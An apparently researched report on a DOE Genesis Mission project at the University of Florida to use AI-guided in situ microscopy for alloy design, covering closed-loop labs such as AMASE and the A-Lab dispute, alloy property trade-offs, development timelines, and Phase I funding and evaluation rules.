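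The run began at 50 °C. A network adapted from YOLO, which Genc and Silverstein also used, measured the peaks in each X-ray pattern. The system looked for the composition at which bismuth's main peak disappeared, since that marks a phase boundary. After each measurement, a statistical model estimated where the boundary was, and the system sent the X-ray beam there. Finding the boundary at one temperature took about six measurements and 40 minutes.

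The system then passed the boundary to a CALPHAD program, which adjusted the energies of the three phases and recalculated the whole phase diagram. The program did this ten times, in less than a minute, to find where the prediction was least certain. The system then chose the temperature within the next 30 °C where the uncertainty was greatest. It could only move to higher temperatures, because heating changed the film irreversibly. The same limit would apply to a metastable alloy in UF's microscope.

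The run took 8 hours and 22 minutes and used 66 measurements at 11 temperatures. Measuring every point on a regular grid would have taken 400 measurements and more than 60 hours, by which time the film would have partly evaporated and oxidised. The time was saved by making fewer measurements, as each one still took about five minutes. Even instant analysis would not have shortened the run much. Once the UF team's software is fast, the team may likewise gain more from choosing tests well than from analysing the results even faster.

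Liang and colleagues reported that the run needed no human intervention, but people had narrowed the problem beforehand by choosing the two metals, making the film, selecting the peaks to follow and assuming that the boundaries lay somewhere in the range they had prepared. The model also contained only three phases, and refitting could change their energies but not add a fourth. This limit matters for UF because finding unexpected phases is an important part of its task.

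*Iterative Thermodynamic Augmentation of Spatially Resolved Analytic Microscopy for Fast-Diffusing Solutes* (2026) criticises AMASE and similar systems, including one that searched for high-temperature alloys, for taking thermodynamic calculations at face value. This seems a little harsh on AMASE, which corrected its calculations after every temperature. But it is a fair warning about any loop in which the model chooses the experiments, because a wrong model can select measurements that don't reveal its errors.

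### The A-Lab dispute

The best-documented case of misinterpreted data in a closed loop comes from A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Robots there mix and heat powders to make compounds that a computer has predicted. An X-ray instrument records each product's diffraction pattern, which software uses to identify what the product contains. If the target compound makes up less than half of the product, the system changes the recipe and tries again.

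*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 new target compounds in 17 days, a 71% success rate. Two more followed with human help. Within days, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the analysis. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others then examined all 43 products.

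Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the materials was new. By their count, A-Lab had correctly made three of its 58 targets, or 5%, and other scientists had already reported all three. They found at least one serious error in 35 of the 36 products that A-Lab had classed as full successes:

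| Error | Products affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were arranged as predicted | 24 |
| A very poor fit between the calculated and measured patterns | 18 |
| A different crystal structure in the analysis from the one predicted | 8 |
| A compound that was already in the standard database | 3 |

The most common error involved disorder. In many crystals, two elements share the same set of positions at random. The predicted compounds had each element in its own positions, which is easier to calculate. One example is Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel. The ordered version should produce an extra diffraction peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had none. The lattice spacing of the product was 0.4203 nanometres, between the 0.4214 of magnesium oxide and the 0.4172 of nickel oxide. If the spacing changes steadily with composition, about 26% of the metal atoms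 were nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe. A-Lab had therefore made a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists had studied for many years.

Sometimes the data could not have shown whether a compound was ordered or disordered. For a compound of magnesium, vanadium, copper and oxygen, the diffraction peak that would distinguish the ordered version lies at 9.3 degrees, but A-Lab's scans did not go below 10.

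Gerbrand Ceder, one of the laboratory's leaders, replied in December 2023 with additional data, which he argued confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later corrected the paper. Their *Author Correction* explains that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science, and the title now refers to "inorganic" instead of "novel" materials. They removed one compound that had been included in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. This confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 reported successes, some of them partial, and left four inconclusive. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), which dates the correction to 2026,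 gives the amended result as 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63%.

The critics were largely right about novelty, but on identification, their count of three is still very far from 36. Part of the gap probably comes from different standards. For some targets, A-Lab had accepted a disordered version when the ordered one did not fit, which Leeman and colleagues counted as an error. The looser standard may be good enough for a chemist who only needs a certain composition, but it would not be good enough for a model of strength, because dislocations move differently through ordered and disordered crystals.

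The same confusion has persisted in prediction software. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that MatterGen, Microsoft's program for designing materials, had proposed a compound already in its training data. The UF team has an advantage because metallurgists expect disorder, since the elements in most alloys share positions at random. Titanium and niobium also scatter electrons quite differently, so any ordering between them should be fairly easy to see. Ordering of the oxygen atoms, which are scarce and scatter weakly, would be much harder to detect.

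### How a misread pattern misdirects the loop

A misread pattern causes one wrong result in an ordinary study, but in a closed loop it also changes the model and the choice of later tests.

In the Bayesian example, the true strength at 600 °C was 1.70 gigapascals. Suppose the software counts the extra disks from double diffraction as precipitates. The precipitates then seem closer together than they are, so the estimated strength is too high, at 2.10 gigapascals. The program raises its prediction for 600 °C to 2.04 ± 0.09 and favours that temperature again. If four more tests contain the same artefact, the prediction becomes 2.09 ± 0.04. The uncertainty shrinks even though the prediction is further from the true strength, because the formula treats every error as random and this one is the same each time. If the physics-based model uses the result, the team may also adjust the energies of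 the phases to explain precipitates that do not exist.

Repeating a measurement therefore does not catch this kind of mistake, but measuring in a different way can. Tilting the sample by a few degrees changes the double diffraction, while a real precipitate stays where it is. A chemical map can show whether the supposed precipitate differs in composition from the metal around it. However, a chemical map could not have caught A-Lab's most common error, because ordered and disordered versions of a compound contain the same elements in the same amounts.

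Software can also compare each diffraction pattern with several explanations. Leeman and colleagues criticised A-Lab for looking mainly for evidence of its target compound, when a mixture of known compounds often explained the pattern at least as well. *Dara* (2025), a program for analysing powder diffraction, now tests multiple hypotheses for each pattern. The UF platform could consider two or three candidate phases and choose the next measurement to distinguish between them.

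A single fit score is not enough to choose between them. Leaving out a weak disk that contains 0.5% of a pattern's brightness barely affects the score, but that disk may be the only sign that the atoms are ordered. A safer rule would be to stop the loop whenever a disk is unexplained or a predicted one is missing.

The program should choose some tests, perhaps one in ten, at random instead of using the model. It would then occasionally measure conditions that the model would not have selected, and a large difference between the measured and predicted results there would show that the model was wrong. This would slow the search slightly.

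Researchers at A-Lab now check the software's readings themselves. For *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a dataset of 1,351 X-ray scans from the laboratory, experts confirmed or rejected each automated analysis and redid the wrong ones by hand. They still could not reliably identify a small fraction of the phases. *AutoXRD* (2026), an AI system for the same kind of data, includes validation checks and supports rather than replaces expert review.

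Each of the UF team's scans contains tens of thousands of patterns, so people could not check every one by hand. They could instead check only the conclusions that change the physics-based model. AMASE changed its model at most once for each of its 11 temperatures, or about once every 45 minutes. At that pace, a researcher could review each change without slowing the experiment much.

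## From faster analysis to stronger, more heat-resistant alloys

The UF team's planned loop would cover microscopy, analysis and modelling, but making a new alloy and proving that it is safe to use require much more. The team has not announced numerical targets for strength, toughness or heat resistance, or said whether it will work first on aerospace, energy or nuclear engineering.

### Why the target properties conflict

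Besides a metal's strength at the start of permanent deformation, called its yield strength, engineers need to know its fracture toughness, K_c, if a part might contain a crack. K_c describes how well the metal stops a crack from growing. A crack of depth a starts to spread when the stress σ reaches roughly

σ√(πa) = K_c

Suppose K_c is 50 megapascals times the square root of a metre. At a stress of 500 megapascals, the part can tolerate a crack 3.2 millimetres deep. If a metallurgist doubles the metal's strength and a designer then doubles the stress, the limit falls to 0.8 millimetres. Strengthening often lowers toughness as well. If K_c fell to 30, the limit would be 0.3 millimetres, and an inspector could easily miss a crack that small.

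Many alloy searches measure ductility, which is how far a metal stretches before it breaks, because the test needs only a small specimen. Ductile metals are usually tough, but ductility doesn't measure how a metal behaves around a crack. The UF team would therefore need separate toughness data to meet the aim in its project's title.

Heat resistance is mostly a matter of creep. A common formula for how fast a metal stretches in this way is

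rate = Aσⁿ exp(−Q/RT)

where A and n are constants for the metal, Q is the energy barrier per mole, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. If Q is 300 kilojoules per mole, a plausible value for nickel, going from 1,000 to 1,050 °C makes the metal creep about three times faster. Even 10 °C makes a difference of about 25%.

Strengthening a metal can also make it creep faster. Small grains strengthen a cold metal, but in a hot one atoms move easily along the grain boundaries, which speeds up creep. Smith, Kantzos and colleagues tested two versions of a NASA alloy at 1,093 °C under 41 megapascals in *The mechanisms underlying the improved high-temperature properties of GRX-810*. The version with grains about 34 micrometres wide lasted 180 hours, and the version with 45-micrometre grains lasted 1,800 hours. Jet engine manufacturers avoid the problem in the hottest blades by casting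 each as a single crystal.

### Testing the jet-engine example

A simple model of a gas turbine mostly supports Spearot's argument that hotter jet engines use fuel more efficiently. A compressor raises the pressure of the air by a factor r, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas drives a turbine as it expands. If the air enters the compressor at temperature T₁ and the gas enters the turbine at T₃, an ideal engine has an output per kilogram of air of

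w = c[T₃(1 − 1/x) − T₁(x − 1)], with x = r^0.286

and an efficiency of

η = 1 − 1/x

Here c is the heat capacity of air, 1.005 kilojoules per kilogram per kelvin. The first term in w is the work the turbine produces, and the second is the work the compressor uses.

T₃ does not appear in the formula for efficiency, so in an ideal engine hotter gas gives more power but no better efficiency at the same pressure ratio. However, output is greatest when x = √(T₃/T₁), so the pressure ratio r that gives the most power rises with T₃, and efficiency rises with r. Real engines also lose energy in the compressor and turbine, and those losses matter less when the output is larger. The table compares gas at 1,600 and 1,700 kelvin, with outside air at 288 kelvin (15 °C). The last row assumes the compressor is 88% efficient and the turbine 90%.

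| Engine | Output per kilogram of air | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, r = 30 | 524 → 587 kJ | 62.2% → 62.2% |
| Ideal, r chosen for greatest output (20 → 22) | 533 → 592 kJ | 57.6% → 58.8% |
| With losses, r = 30 | 359 → 416 kJ | 46.2% → 47.3% |

An extra 100 degrees therefore raises efficiency by about one percentage point and output by 11 to 16%. The extra output lets an aircraft fly with a smaller, lighter engine core, which also saves fuel.

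Engines cool their blades with air from the compressor, so the metal does not have to get a full 100 degrees hotter when the gas does. If the cooling keeps the metal halfway between the temperature of that air (826 kelvin in the example with losses) and that of the gas, the blade is at 940 °C in the first case and 990 °C in the second. An alloy that could tolerate 50 degrees more would be enough. The designer could instead keep the gas temperature the same and use less cooling air, which would also improve efficiency.

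### The limits of nickel alloys

Turbine-blade materials have gradually improved to a working temperature of about 1,100 °C, according to DOE's National Energy Technology Laboratory. Pure nickel melts at 1,455 °C, and nickel alloys melt at lower temperatures. The precipitates that give these alloys much of their strength dissolve at even lower temperatures. Smith and colleagues attributed a steep loss of strength in CMSX-4, a single-crystal blade alloy, to its precipitates dissolving at around 1,200 °C. *Physics-guided inverse design of Co-based superalloys* is one of several attempts to use machine learning to raise this limit in cobalt alloys.

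Progress with nickel alloys has slowed. According to a funding call from ARPA-E, DOE's agency for high-risk energy research, reposted by Empower Innovation, development of nickel and cobalt blade alloys "has plateaued". Elizabeth Opila, who works on turbine coatings, told the University of Virginia (2020) that in the turbine industry "a ten-degree improvement is cause for celebration". By the creep formula, an alloy that can run ten degrees hotter would last roughly a quarter longer at the old temperature.

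ARPA-E's programme for new blade materials aims much higher. The Department of Energy set targets of 1,300 °C for the material alone and 1,800 °C with coatings and cooling. GE Research (2020) joined the programme with a plan for blades that could work at 1,700 °C, which it hoped would help raise the efficiency of power-station turbines above 65%. These plants reach such efficiencies by using the turbine's waste heat to make steam.

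Ravit Silverstein's group has studied titanium–niobium alloys, which belong to a family that might one day make this kind of jump because niobium melts at about 2,477 °C. But niobium oxidises quickly in hot air, so strength alone would not make such an alloy usable in an engine.

### What a reactor adds

Metals in a reactor also have to withstand neutrons. In a head-on collision, a neutron with an energy of one million electronvolts can transfer about 80,000 electronvolts to a titanium atom, while the microscope's electrons can transfer at most 11 electronvolts. An atom struck by such a neutron knocks many others out of place, and over the years the resulting defects harden the metal, make it brittle and can cause it to swell. Neutrons also turn some of the nickel in an alloy into other elements, producing helium that collects at grain boundaries and weakens them.

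The metal must resist corrosion by the coolant, and it should not absorb too many neutrons or stay radioactive for too long. Lasting radioactivity is a problem for the UF team's niobium alloys, because neutrons turn some niobium into an isotope with a half-life of about 20,000 years. Heating and pulling a sample in a microscope doesn't test any of these properties. The team would also have to study samples irradiated in a reactor or an ion accelerator before it could claim much about nuclear use.

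### From an idea to a part in service

Choosing candidate alloys can be quick. In *High-Throughput Exploration of Refractory High-Entropy Alloys for Strength and Plasticity*, Giles, Shortt and colleagues (2025) used machine-learning models that each predicted the properties of about 100,000 alloys in a few minutes on one processor.

Making and testing even a few alloys takes weeks. BIRDSHOT, an alloy-discovery programme led by Texas A&M University, works in rounds of up to 16 alloys. In its latest campaign, the researchers melted about 35 grams of metal for each alloy, flipped the ingot and remelted it ten times to mix the elements, and then kept it in a furnace for 24 hours. They rolled it to about 40% of its original thickness, heated it again and cut out specimens.

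Mulukutla, Person and colleagues (2024), in *Illustrating an Effective Workflow for Accelerated Materials Discovery*, described the programme's original plan, which allowed two months for each round. Machining and polishing slowed the work, and some batches needed several days of polishing. Hardness tests left 144 tiny dents per round, which the researchers initially had to measure by hand. They estimate that going from first trials to a developed material typically takes decades.

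Creep tests are slow by nature. One sample of NASA's GRX-810 alloy lasted 6,500 hours at 1,093 °C before it broke. That is about nine months, the full length of a Phase I project under the Department of Energy's call for applications, *The Genesis Mission* (2026).

A manufacturer then has to scale up from 35 grams to tonnes. Large castings cool more slowly, which gives the elements time to separate. The company must also learn to forge, machine and join the new metal. For qualification, engineers test samples from several batches to establish the lowest strength and shortest life that a designer can rely on. DOE-funded researchers spent about 12 years qualifying Alloy 617, a nickel alloy that metallurgists had already known for decades, for use in high-temperature reactors. It was added to the American engineering code for reactor components around 2020.

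### How much time faster analysis saves

Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster, also applies to a whole research cycle. In this case, p is the share of the cycle that researchers spend on analysis, and s is 100, the speed-up UF expects for data interpretation.

| Share spent on analysis | Speed-up of the cycle | New length of a 60-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
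| 10% | 1.1 times | 54 days |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 30 days |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 6.5 days |

UF has not announced the share for its own work. It is probably high when the researchers study a metal they already have. If they spend 4 days preparing and testing a sample and 16 days analysing the data, p is 0.8 and the cycle becomes 4.8 times faster. The share is lower when they have to make a new alloy each time. If analysis takes two weeks of a 60-day cycle, the cycle becomes only 1.3 times faster. The platform is therefore likely to speed up the study of how alloys deform much more than the production of new ones.

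The effect on the total development time is smaller still. If a team needs N cycles of length t, and scale-up and qualification take a further time Q, the total is

T = Nt + Q

In an invented example, an alloy that needs 20 two-month cycles and ten years of scale-up and qualification takes 13.3 years. If analysis is half of each cycle and becomes 100 times faster, the total falls to 11.7 years, a saving of 12%. Halving the number of cycles as well would cut it to 10.8 years. Scale-up and qualification would have to be much shorter for faster analysis to change the total dramatically.

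### Alloys that models and AI have produced

Computer models have already helped design better alloys, with and without AI. NASA designed GRX-810 mainly with CALPHAD, a thermodynamic method that the UF team is also likely to use. NASA's researchers ran about ten million calculations to find additions to a nickel–cobalt–chromium alloy that would strengthen it without forming unwanted phases or making it crack during 3D printing. They then coated the metal powder with yttrium oxide particles about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide and melted it into shape with a laser.

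At 1,093 °C and 21 megapascals, GRX-810 took between 2,800 and 5,000 hours to stretch by 1%, depending on its grain size. A printed version of the common superalloy 718 took 2.2 hours. The improvement is huge, but 718 is weak at that temperature. GRX-810 was stronger than CMSX-4 only at 1,200 °C and above, so it is not an obvious replacement for the best blades at the temperatures where they work today. It is more useful for parts with complicated shapes, which are easier to print than to cast.

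The BIRDSHOT searches used AI to choose the alloys. In the first campaign, described in *Accelerated Multi-Objective Alloy Discovery through Efficient Bayesian Methods* (2024), Hastings, Mulukutla and colleagues started with 53,124 mixtures of up to six elements and filtered them down to 2,437. After five rounds, they had found a set of alloys with the best compromises between hardness, resistance to fast loading and the ability to harden while stretching. They reported exploring 0.15% of the feasible alloys. This percentage seems to refer to the original 53,124, which would mean they explored about 80 alloys. Eighty would be 3.3% of the 2,437 that passed the filters, so the search was still efficient, but less so than 0.15% suggests.

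The second campaign allowed eight elements. In *A BRAVE Alloy Design Campaign (Bayesian Risk-aware Alloy discovery and Exploration)*, Mulukutla, Khatamsaz and colleagues (2026) selected 48 alloys from about 27,000 candidates in three rounds. The strongest reached about 1,480 megapascals and stretched by 50%. They calculated strength from the true stress, which accounts for the specimen getting thinner as it stretches. The more usual calculation, which uses the original cross-section, would give roughly 990 megapascals. That is still impressive for such a ductile metal, but the team did all its tensile tests at room temperature, so the results are not evidence of heat resistance.

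Of the campaign's 48 alloys, seven failed during processing and eight formed a brittle second phase called sigma. The search software estimated the risk of sigma but not of processing failures, and nine of the 16 alloys in the last round failed in one of these ways. Some of the failures came from searching near the strongest alloys. Vanadium made the alloys stronger but also encouraged sigma to form, so the strongest alloys were close in composition to the ones that failed.

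Giles and colleagues screened 101,277 refractory alloys for strength at high temperature and made six. One, an equal mixture of chromium, molybdenum, niobium, tantalum and vanadium, had a yield strength of 1,330 megapascals at 900 °C and could deform by 31.7% at room temperature. Earlier alloys with similar ductility had reached only about 300 megapascals at 800 °C. This is probably the most relevant result for the UF team, because it combines heat resistance with room-temperature ductility in a refractory alloy. But the researchers compressed their samples instead of pulling them. Compression tends to close cracks, so an alloy that performs well under it may still be brittle when pulled.

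Oxidation is another serious obstacle for these metals. In *Active Learning Discovery of High Temperature Oxidation Resistant Refractory Complex Concentrated Alloys*, Bejjipurapu, Karumuri and colleagues (2025) used a similar AI method to choose six batches of five alloys. Some alloys in the first batch gained more than 90 milligrams of oxygen per square centimetre in 24 hours at 1,000 °C. By the fourth batch, the team had found two that gained less than 1 milligram because they formed a protective layer of aluminium oxide.

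The layer grows more slowly as it thickens, so the weight gain is roughly proportional to the square root of time. The better alloy's gain of 0.6 milligrams after 24 hours would become about 12 after 10,000 hours, if the layer survived that long. With that gain, an aluminium oxide layer would be around 65 micrometres thick and might well flake off, so the alloy needs much longer tests.

A self-driving laboratory at the University of Toronto found six promising nickel–cobalt–chromium alloys in a few weeks. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reported that one of them outperformed the standard alloy Inconel 625 by 4.5% in tests for use at up to 600 °C, and that another was 85% more resistant to oxidation at up to 1,000 °C. The 4.5% gain is modest, but the alloy has only three elements, compared with more than ten in Inconel 625.

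### Can a better understanding shorten the work?

The main argument for the UF approach is that researchers who understand why a metal is strong can rule out many alloys without making them. *Data-driven exploration of the strength-ductility synergy in refractory high-entropy alloys* (2026) gives an example for alloys of niobium, molybdenum, tantalum and tungsten. The strength of these alloys at high temperature depends mostly on how easily edge dislocations can move. The researchers found that strength rises in proportion to how unevenly the surrounding atoms push on the dislocation. They used this relationship to predict the strength of every mixture of the four metals, and found that some unequal mixtures should be stronger than the equal mixture used in most experiments.

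Microscopy can also show when an alloy performs poorly because of its processing rather than its composition. In the second BIRDSHOT campaign, several alloys broke early or gave inconsistent results because their grains had not fully re-formed after rolling. The software treated composition as the only variable, so it could have rejected a good mixture because of a poor heat treatment. Xinhua's *Scientists create "super alloy" that rewrites century of alloy design* (2026) reported that slower heating at lower temperatures made an alloy of titanium, hafnium, tantalum, niobium and zirconium twice as strong as the conventional process did. A platform that measures the microstructure directly should be much better at finding such improvements.

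GRX-810 is a less clear-cut example. Its designers' search for a composition left out yttrium and oxygen, the two elements in the particles they added. Smith and colleagues later used atomic-scale microscopy and quantum-mechanical calculations and found that the particles had an unusual crystal structure and were finer and more numerous than those in similar alloys. They concluded that these features explained much of the alloy's performance. The findings came several years after the alloy, too late to shorten the original search, but they could help with the next one.

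The strongest objection is that manufacture and qualification limit how soon new alloys can be used, however quickly researchers find them. In *Will The Real Superalloy Please Stand Up?*, Goulding (2026) accepts that most announcements of record-breaking alloys describe real advances, but observes that the new metals rarely replace steel overnight. Alloy 617, for example, was discovered long before its 12 years of qualification began. The objection is largely right about how long it takes to put a new metal into an engine or reactor.

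Knowledge of mechanisms might still shorten qualification, because engineers already use short, hot creep tests to predict long lives at lower temperatures. A common rule, the Larson–Miller relation, assumes that for a given stress the quantity

P = T(20 + log₁₀ t)

stays the same, where T is the absolute temperature and t is the time to failure in hours. A part that must last 100,000 hours (more than 11 years) at 900 °C has a P of about 29,300. At 1,000 °C, the same P corresponds to about 1,100 hours, or 45 days.

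The rule fails if the metal deforms differently at the two temperatures, for example because its precipitates dissolve at a temperature between them. The UF team could use in situ microscopy to look for such a change and a physics-based model to estimate its effect on the part's life. Regulators would probably still require some long tests, but engineers could stop work on a bad alloy years earlier.

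## What the team must show in the nine-month first phase

In the nine months of Phase I, the UF team must give DOE numerical evidence that AI improves the research enough to justify a much larger project. DOE does not expect a finished alloy in that time; qualifying a new one can take more than a decade.

### The money and the review

A Phase I award of $500,000 to $750,000 has to cover the whole team, including overheads, according to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026). Even the largest award comes to about $83,000 a month over the nine months. DOE usually makes a single award to the lead institution, which pays its partners out of it.

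At six months, DOE makes a "go/no-go" decision on whether the team may compete for Phase II. A team can ask to postpone the decision by up to three months to finish planned work, such as experiments. DOE expects only "a small fraction" of the teams that pass to win a Phase II award, and all other projects end.

Phase II lasts three years, and DOE plans to pay three to five times the Phase I rate in each year. The lowest and highest totals are therefore

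$500,000 × (12/9) × 3 × 3 years = $6 million

$750,000 × (12/9) × 5 × 3 years = $15 million

The Department of Energy has already made 12 awards to teams that went straight to Phase II. These average $13.25 million, close to the top of this range. At the same average, 30 more awards would cost about $400 million over three years. DOE expected to have only $294 million for the whole competition from its current and earlier budgets, which helps explain why most Phase I teams will go no further.

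### Has the work begun?

The July selection only opened negotiations, which the Department of Energy (DOE) can still cancel for any reason. The University of Florida repeated its announcement on its mechanical engineering department's website on 4 August, but it has not announced a signed agreement or a start date. The best sign of progress is the 2026 paper by Genc and colleagues, which credits the Genesis Mission award. The team has probably begun work, but the paper does not show whether DOE has started paying.

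The Department of Energy (DOE) is using "other transaction" agreements, which are more flexible than ordinary research grants. According to DOE's *Informational Webinar* (2026), it offers a fast-track version with fixed terms, and a university that wants to change those terms has to wait longer. DOE either reimburses a team's costs or pays when the team reaches agreed milestones, in which case a failed experiment could delay a payment.

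### An awkward calendar

The Department of Energy told applicants to budget for 1 July 2026 to 31 March 2027 but announced its selections three weeks after that period began, so the UF project is probably running late. The go/no-go review can take place no earlier than six months after an award starts, but Phase I teams must apply for Phase II by 17 December 2026. The table compares these dates for three possible start dates.

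| Start of the award | Time until the Phase II deadline | Earliest review | Review after a full extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | 5.5 months | 1 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 |
| 1 September 2026 | 3.5 months | 1 March 2027 | 1 June 2027 |
| 1 October 2026 | 2.5 months | 1 April 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

In every case, the team has to apply before its review, and a late start would leave it with few results to include.

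There is no sign that the Department of Energy (DOE) has since changed the deadline, though it may have. DOE's official listing still gave 17 December in late August. *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot* (2026), a separate call for applications that DOE updated on 7 October, links to the April version of the main call.

Missing the deadline might not end the team's chances. DOE accepts late applications, though it may decline them without review. It also plans another competition for both phases in fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Funding is a bigger uncertainty, because new Phase II awards depend on the 2027 budget, which isn't settled.

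### What DOE means by AI advantage

In Phase I, the Department of Energy asks each team to demonstrate a working research process and measure its "AI advantage", which roughly means how much better or faster the research becomes with AI. The measurements should show whether the approach could lead to "a transformative scientific capability".

DOE's examples of success include better predictions, faster experiments and a closer connection between data and experiments. A team could also measure how its results improve with more data or computing power, or propose its own measures. The examples include no minimum score, but DOE required teams that applied directly for Phase II this year to include preliminary results showing that AI had sped up or improved their work. The UF team will probably need similar results.

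### Tests that would suit this project

Neither DOE nor UF has published tests for this project. The tests suggested here apply DOE's general examples to the team's plans and are not official requirements.

The team should first show how long analysis takes, since UF expects a speed-up of more than 100 times. It should publish the baseline for this comparison and measure the time from the last recorded pattern until a researcher would trust the results enough to put them into the physics-based model, including the time people spend correcting the software.

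The measured speed-up also depends on how the team averages its results. Suppose two datasets each take 100 hours to analyse today. The new software finishes one in half an hour, which is 200 times faster. The other contains an unfamiliar phase and takes 20 hours, which is 5 times faster. The average of the two speed-ups is 102.5, so the team could report that it had beaten its target. But the total time falls from 200 hours to 20.5, a speed-up of only about 10 times. The total is the better measure because it shows how much time the researchers save.

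Accuracy is harder to test fairly. Neighbouring points in a scan often produce almost identical patterns, so test patterns picked at random from scans used for training will be nearly the same as ones the network was trained on. The team should keep at least one whole alloy out of the training data. An expert would then label some of that alloy's patterns without seeing the software's answers.

If the software makes no mistakes on n independent patterns, its true error rate p could still be above zero. The highest plausible value, at 95% confidence, comes from

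(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A perfect score on 300 patterns would therefore suggest an error rate below about 1%. The patterns would have to come from many grains, because 300 patterns from one grain are hardly better evidence than a single pattern. It would also help if the alloy contained a phase missing from the training data, to test whether the software reports it as unknown or misidentifies it.

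Predictions about new experiments would be the most convincing evidence, because software can read patterns quickly and accurately without helping anyone design an alloy. The team would record what its model predicts, such as the spacing of precipitates at an untested temperature or load, and then run the experiment. It should compare the model's predictions with those from a simple rule, such as assuming that the trend from earlier tests continues.

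If the model were no better than the rule, it would come closer to the measurement about half the time by chance. It would win all five of five tests with a probability of

(1/2)⁵ ≈ 3%

The chance of winning at least four of five experiments by luck is 19%, so the model would need to win all five. Five is a realistic number for Phase I. If each test takes 20 days, including analysis, six months is enough for nine, although damaged samples and limited microscope time would reduce that number. Precipitate spacing and the strength of tiny samples are suitable to predict, but toughness is not, because the samples are too small.

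DOE is also interested in how an approach is likely to progress, so the team could measure how quickly errors fall as it adds training data. Suppose four times as much data reduces the error rate from 8% to 6%. If every further fourfold increase also cuts the error by a quarter, getting from there to 3% would take about 28 times as much data. That might be practical with simulated patterns but not with patterns that people label by hand.

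### The focus area

DOE divided its competition into numbered topics and focus areas, and a Phase I team could apply in only one. UF has not named its focus area, but judging from the wording, the best match is 12-B, Structural Materials. That area calls for interpretable AI models and "agentic experimental workflows" to understand how materials behave under stress and to design their mechanical behaviour. The project's official title likewise describes an agentic system for designing strong, tough alloys.

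Two other focus areas could fit the project. Focus area 12-F covers closed-loop systems for discovering materials, including high-temperature structural ones, but it also includes manufacturing and faster qualification, which UF has not announced as part of its work. Focus area 11-C covers AI that finds results current scientific models cannot explain and proposes new hypotheses. This resembles part of the UF plan, but 11-C is not specifically about metals.

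The difference could affect the team's next application. In fiscal 2026, DOE accepted Phase II applications in 12-B but not in 12-F, and it has not decided which areas to include in 2027. Phase I teams in every area will have a go/no-go review, and a Phase II application can combine several areas.

### Partners and costs

A Phase I team needs partners from at least two of three groups: national laboratories or DOE user facilities, companies, and universities or other organisations. UF and Thermo Fisher Scientific together meet this rule. A Phase II team must include at least one company and at least one national laboratory or user facility. UF has not named a laboratory or user facility as a partner, so it will probably have to find one before it applies for Phase II.

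Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory would be a sensible partner because it has its own alloy-design project and experience linking microscopes to supercomputers. DOE allows Phase I teams to merge or add new members for Phase II, so the two groups could apply together. A partner does not have to receive DOE money, but it must contribute ideas or expertise to the research.

Companies that take DOE money must pay at least 20% of the cost of their own research. DOE also expects a team's companies together to receive no more than about 20% of the requested budget. In a $750,000 project, Thermo Fisher could receive up to about $150,000. If it did, it would have to contribute at least $37,500 of its own money, which is 20% of a $187,500 total. It would owe nothing under the cost-sharing rule if it joined as an unfunded partner. UF has not announced which arrangement it chose.

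The rule is much stricter for demonstration and commercial work. Non-federal sources must cover half the cost, even if a university does the work. Developing software to read diffraction patterns is clearly research, but installing a finished version for routine use might count as demonstration. That could make the later stages considerably more expensive for UF and its partners.

### Sharing the data and models

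DOE expects teams to put their data and AI models on the Genesis Mission's shared platform when practical. Teams must describe the files well enough for other authorised users to find and reuse them. Files on the platform are not necessarily public. Phase I teams submit a plan for managing and sharing data when they receive the award, while Phase II teams must include one in their application.

Microscope data need detailed descriptions. Another group would need to know the magnification, beam settings and sample thickness, as well as the temperature and load at the time of each scan. Failed tests would be worth sharing too, because a network trained only on clean data may do badly on the imperfect data from ordinary microscope sessions.

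Thermo Fisher's involvement may complicate DOE's goal of letting other researchers reuse the project's tools, because the company could reasonably want to protect the software that controls its instruments. DOE advises teams to settle intellectual property questions before signing an agreement. One solution would be to share the analysis software and keep the code for each microscope separate.

### Bringing the software to user facilities

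The University of Florida plans to deploy the platform at user facilities in the long term, so the team does not have to do this in Phase I. But a Phase II application that relies on experiments at a user facility may need written confirmation of access from the facility's manager, as DOE required this year. Partnering with a facility would make this confirmation easier to get and would also meet the Phase II partner rule.

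The software would have to work with other cameras, file formats and data rates, and with materials the developers did not choose. A good early test would be to give it to a visiting scientist with an unfamiliar alloy and see how often that person needs the developers' help.

DOE encourages Phase II teams to build specialised tools on top of the programme's general ones so that other groups can use them in their own work. For UF, this probably means keeping the program that finds diffraction disks separate from the one that chooses the next experiment. An X-ray facility could then use only the second program.

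### Is a nine-month award a good idea?

The Department of Energy's approach lets it try many ideas without committing millions of dollars to each. Energy Secretary Chris Wright saw the large number of good proposals as a sign of "even greater opportunities for future investment". Darío Gil, who directs the programme, hopes the teams will show what AI and science can achieve together.

The awards include money and access to the federal platform, and Nvidia has committed computing resources and expertise to the programme, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). However, DOE did not guarantee Phase II applicants all the computing time they would need.

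The competition also took a lot of researchers' time. If each of the roughly 5,000 applications took 100 hours to write, which is only a guess, the total was 500,000 hours, or about 1,800 hours for each of the 278 projects selected in July. That is around a year of full-time work per award, which is a lot for a nine-month award, though some of the work would still be useful to DOE if rejected teams reused their proposals.

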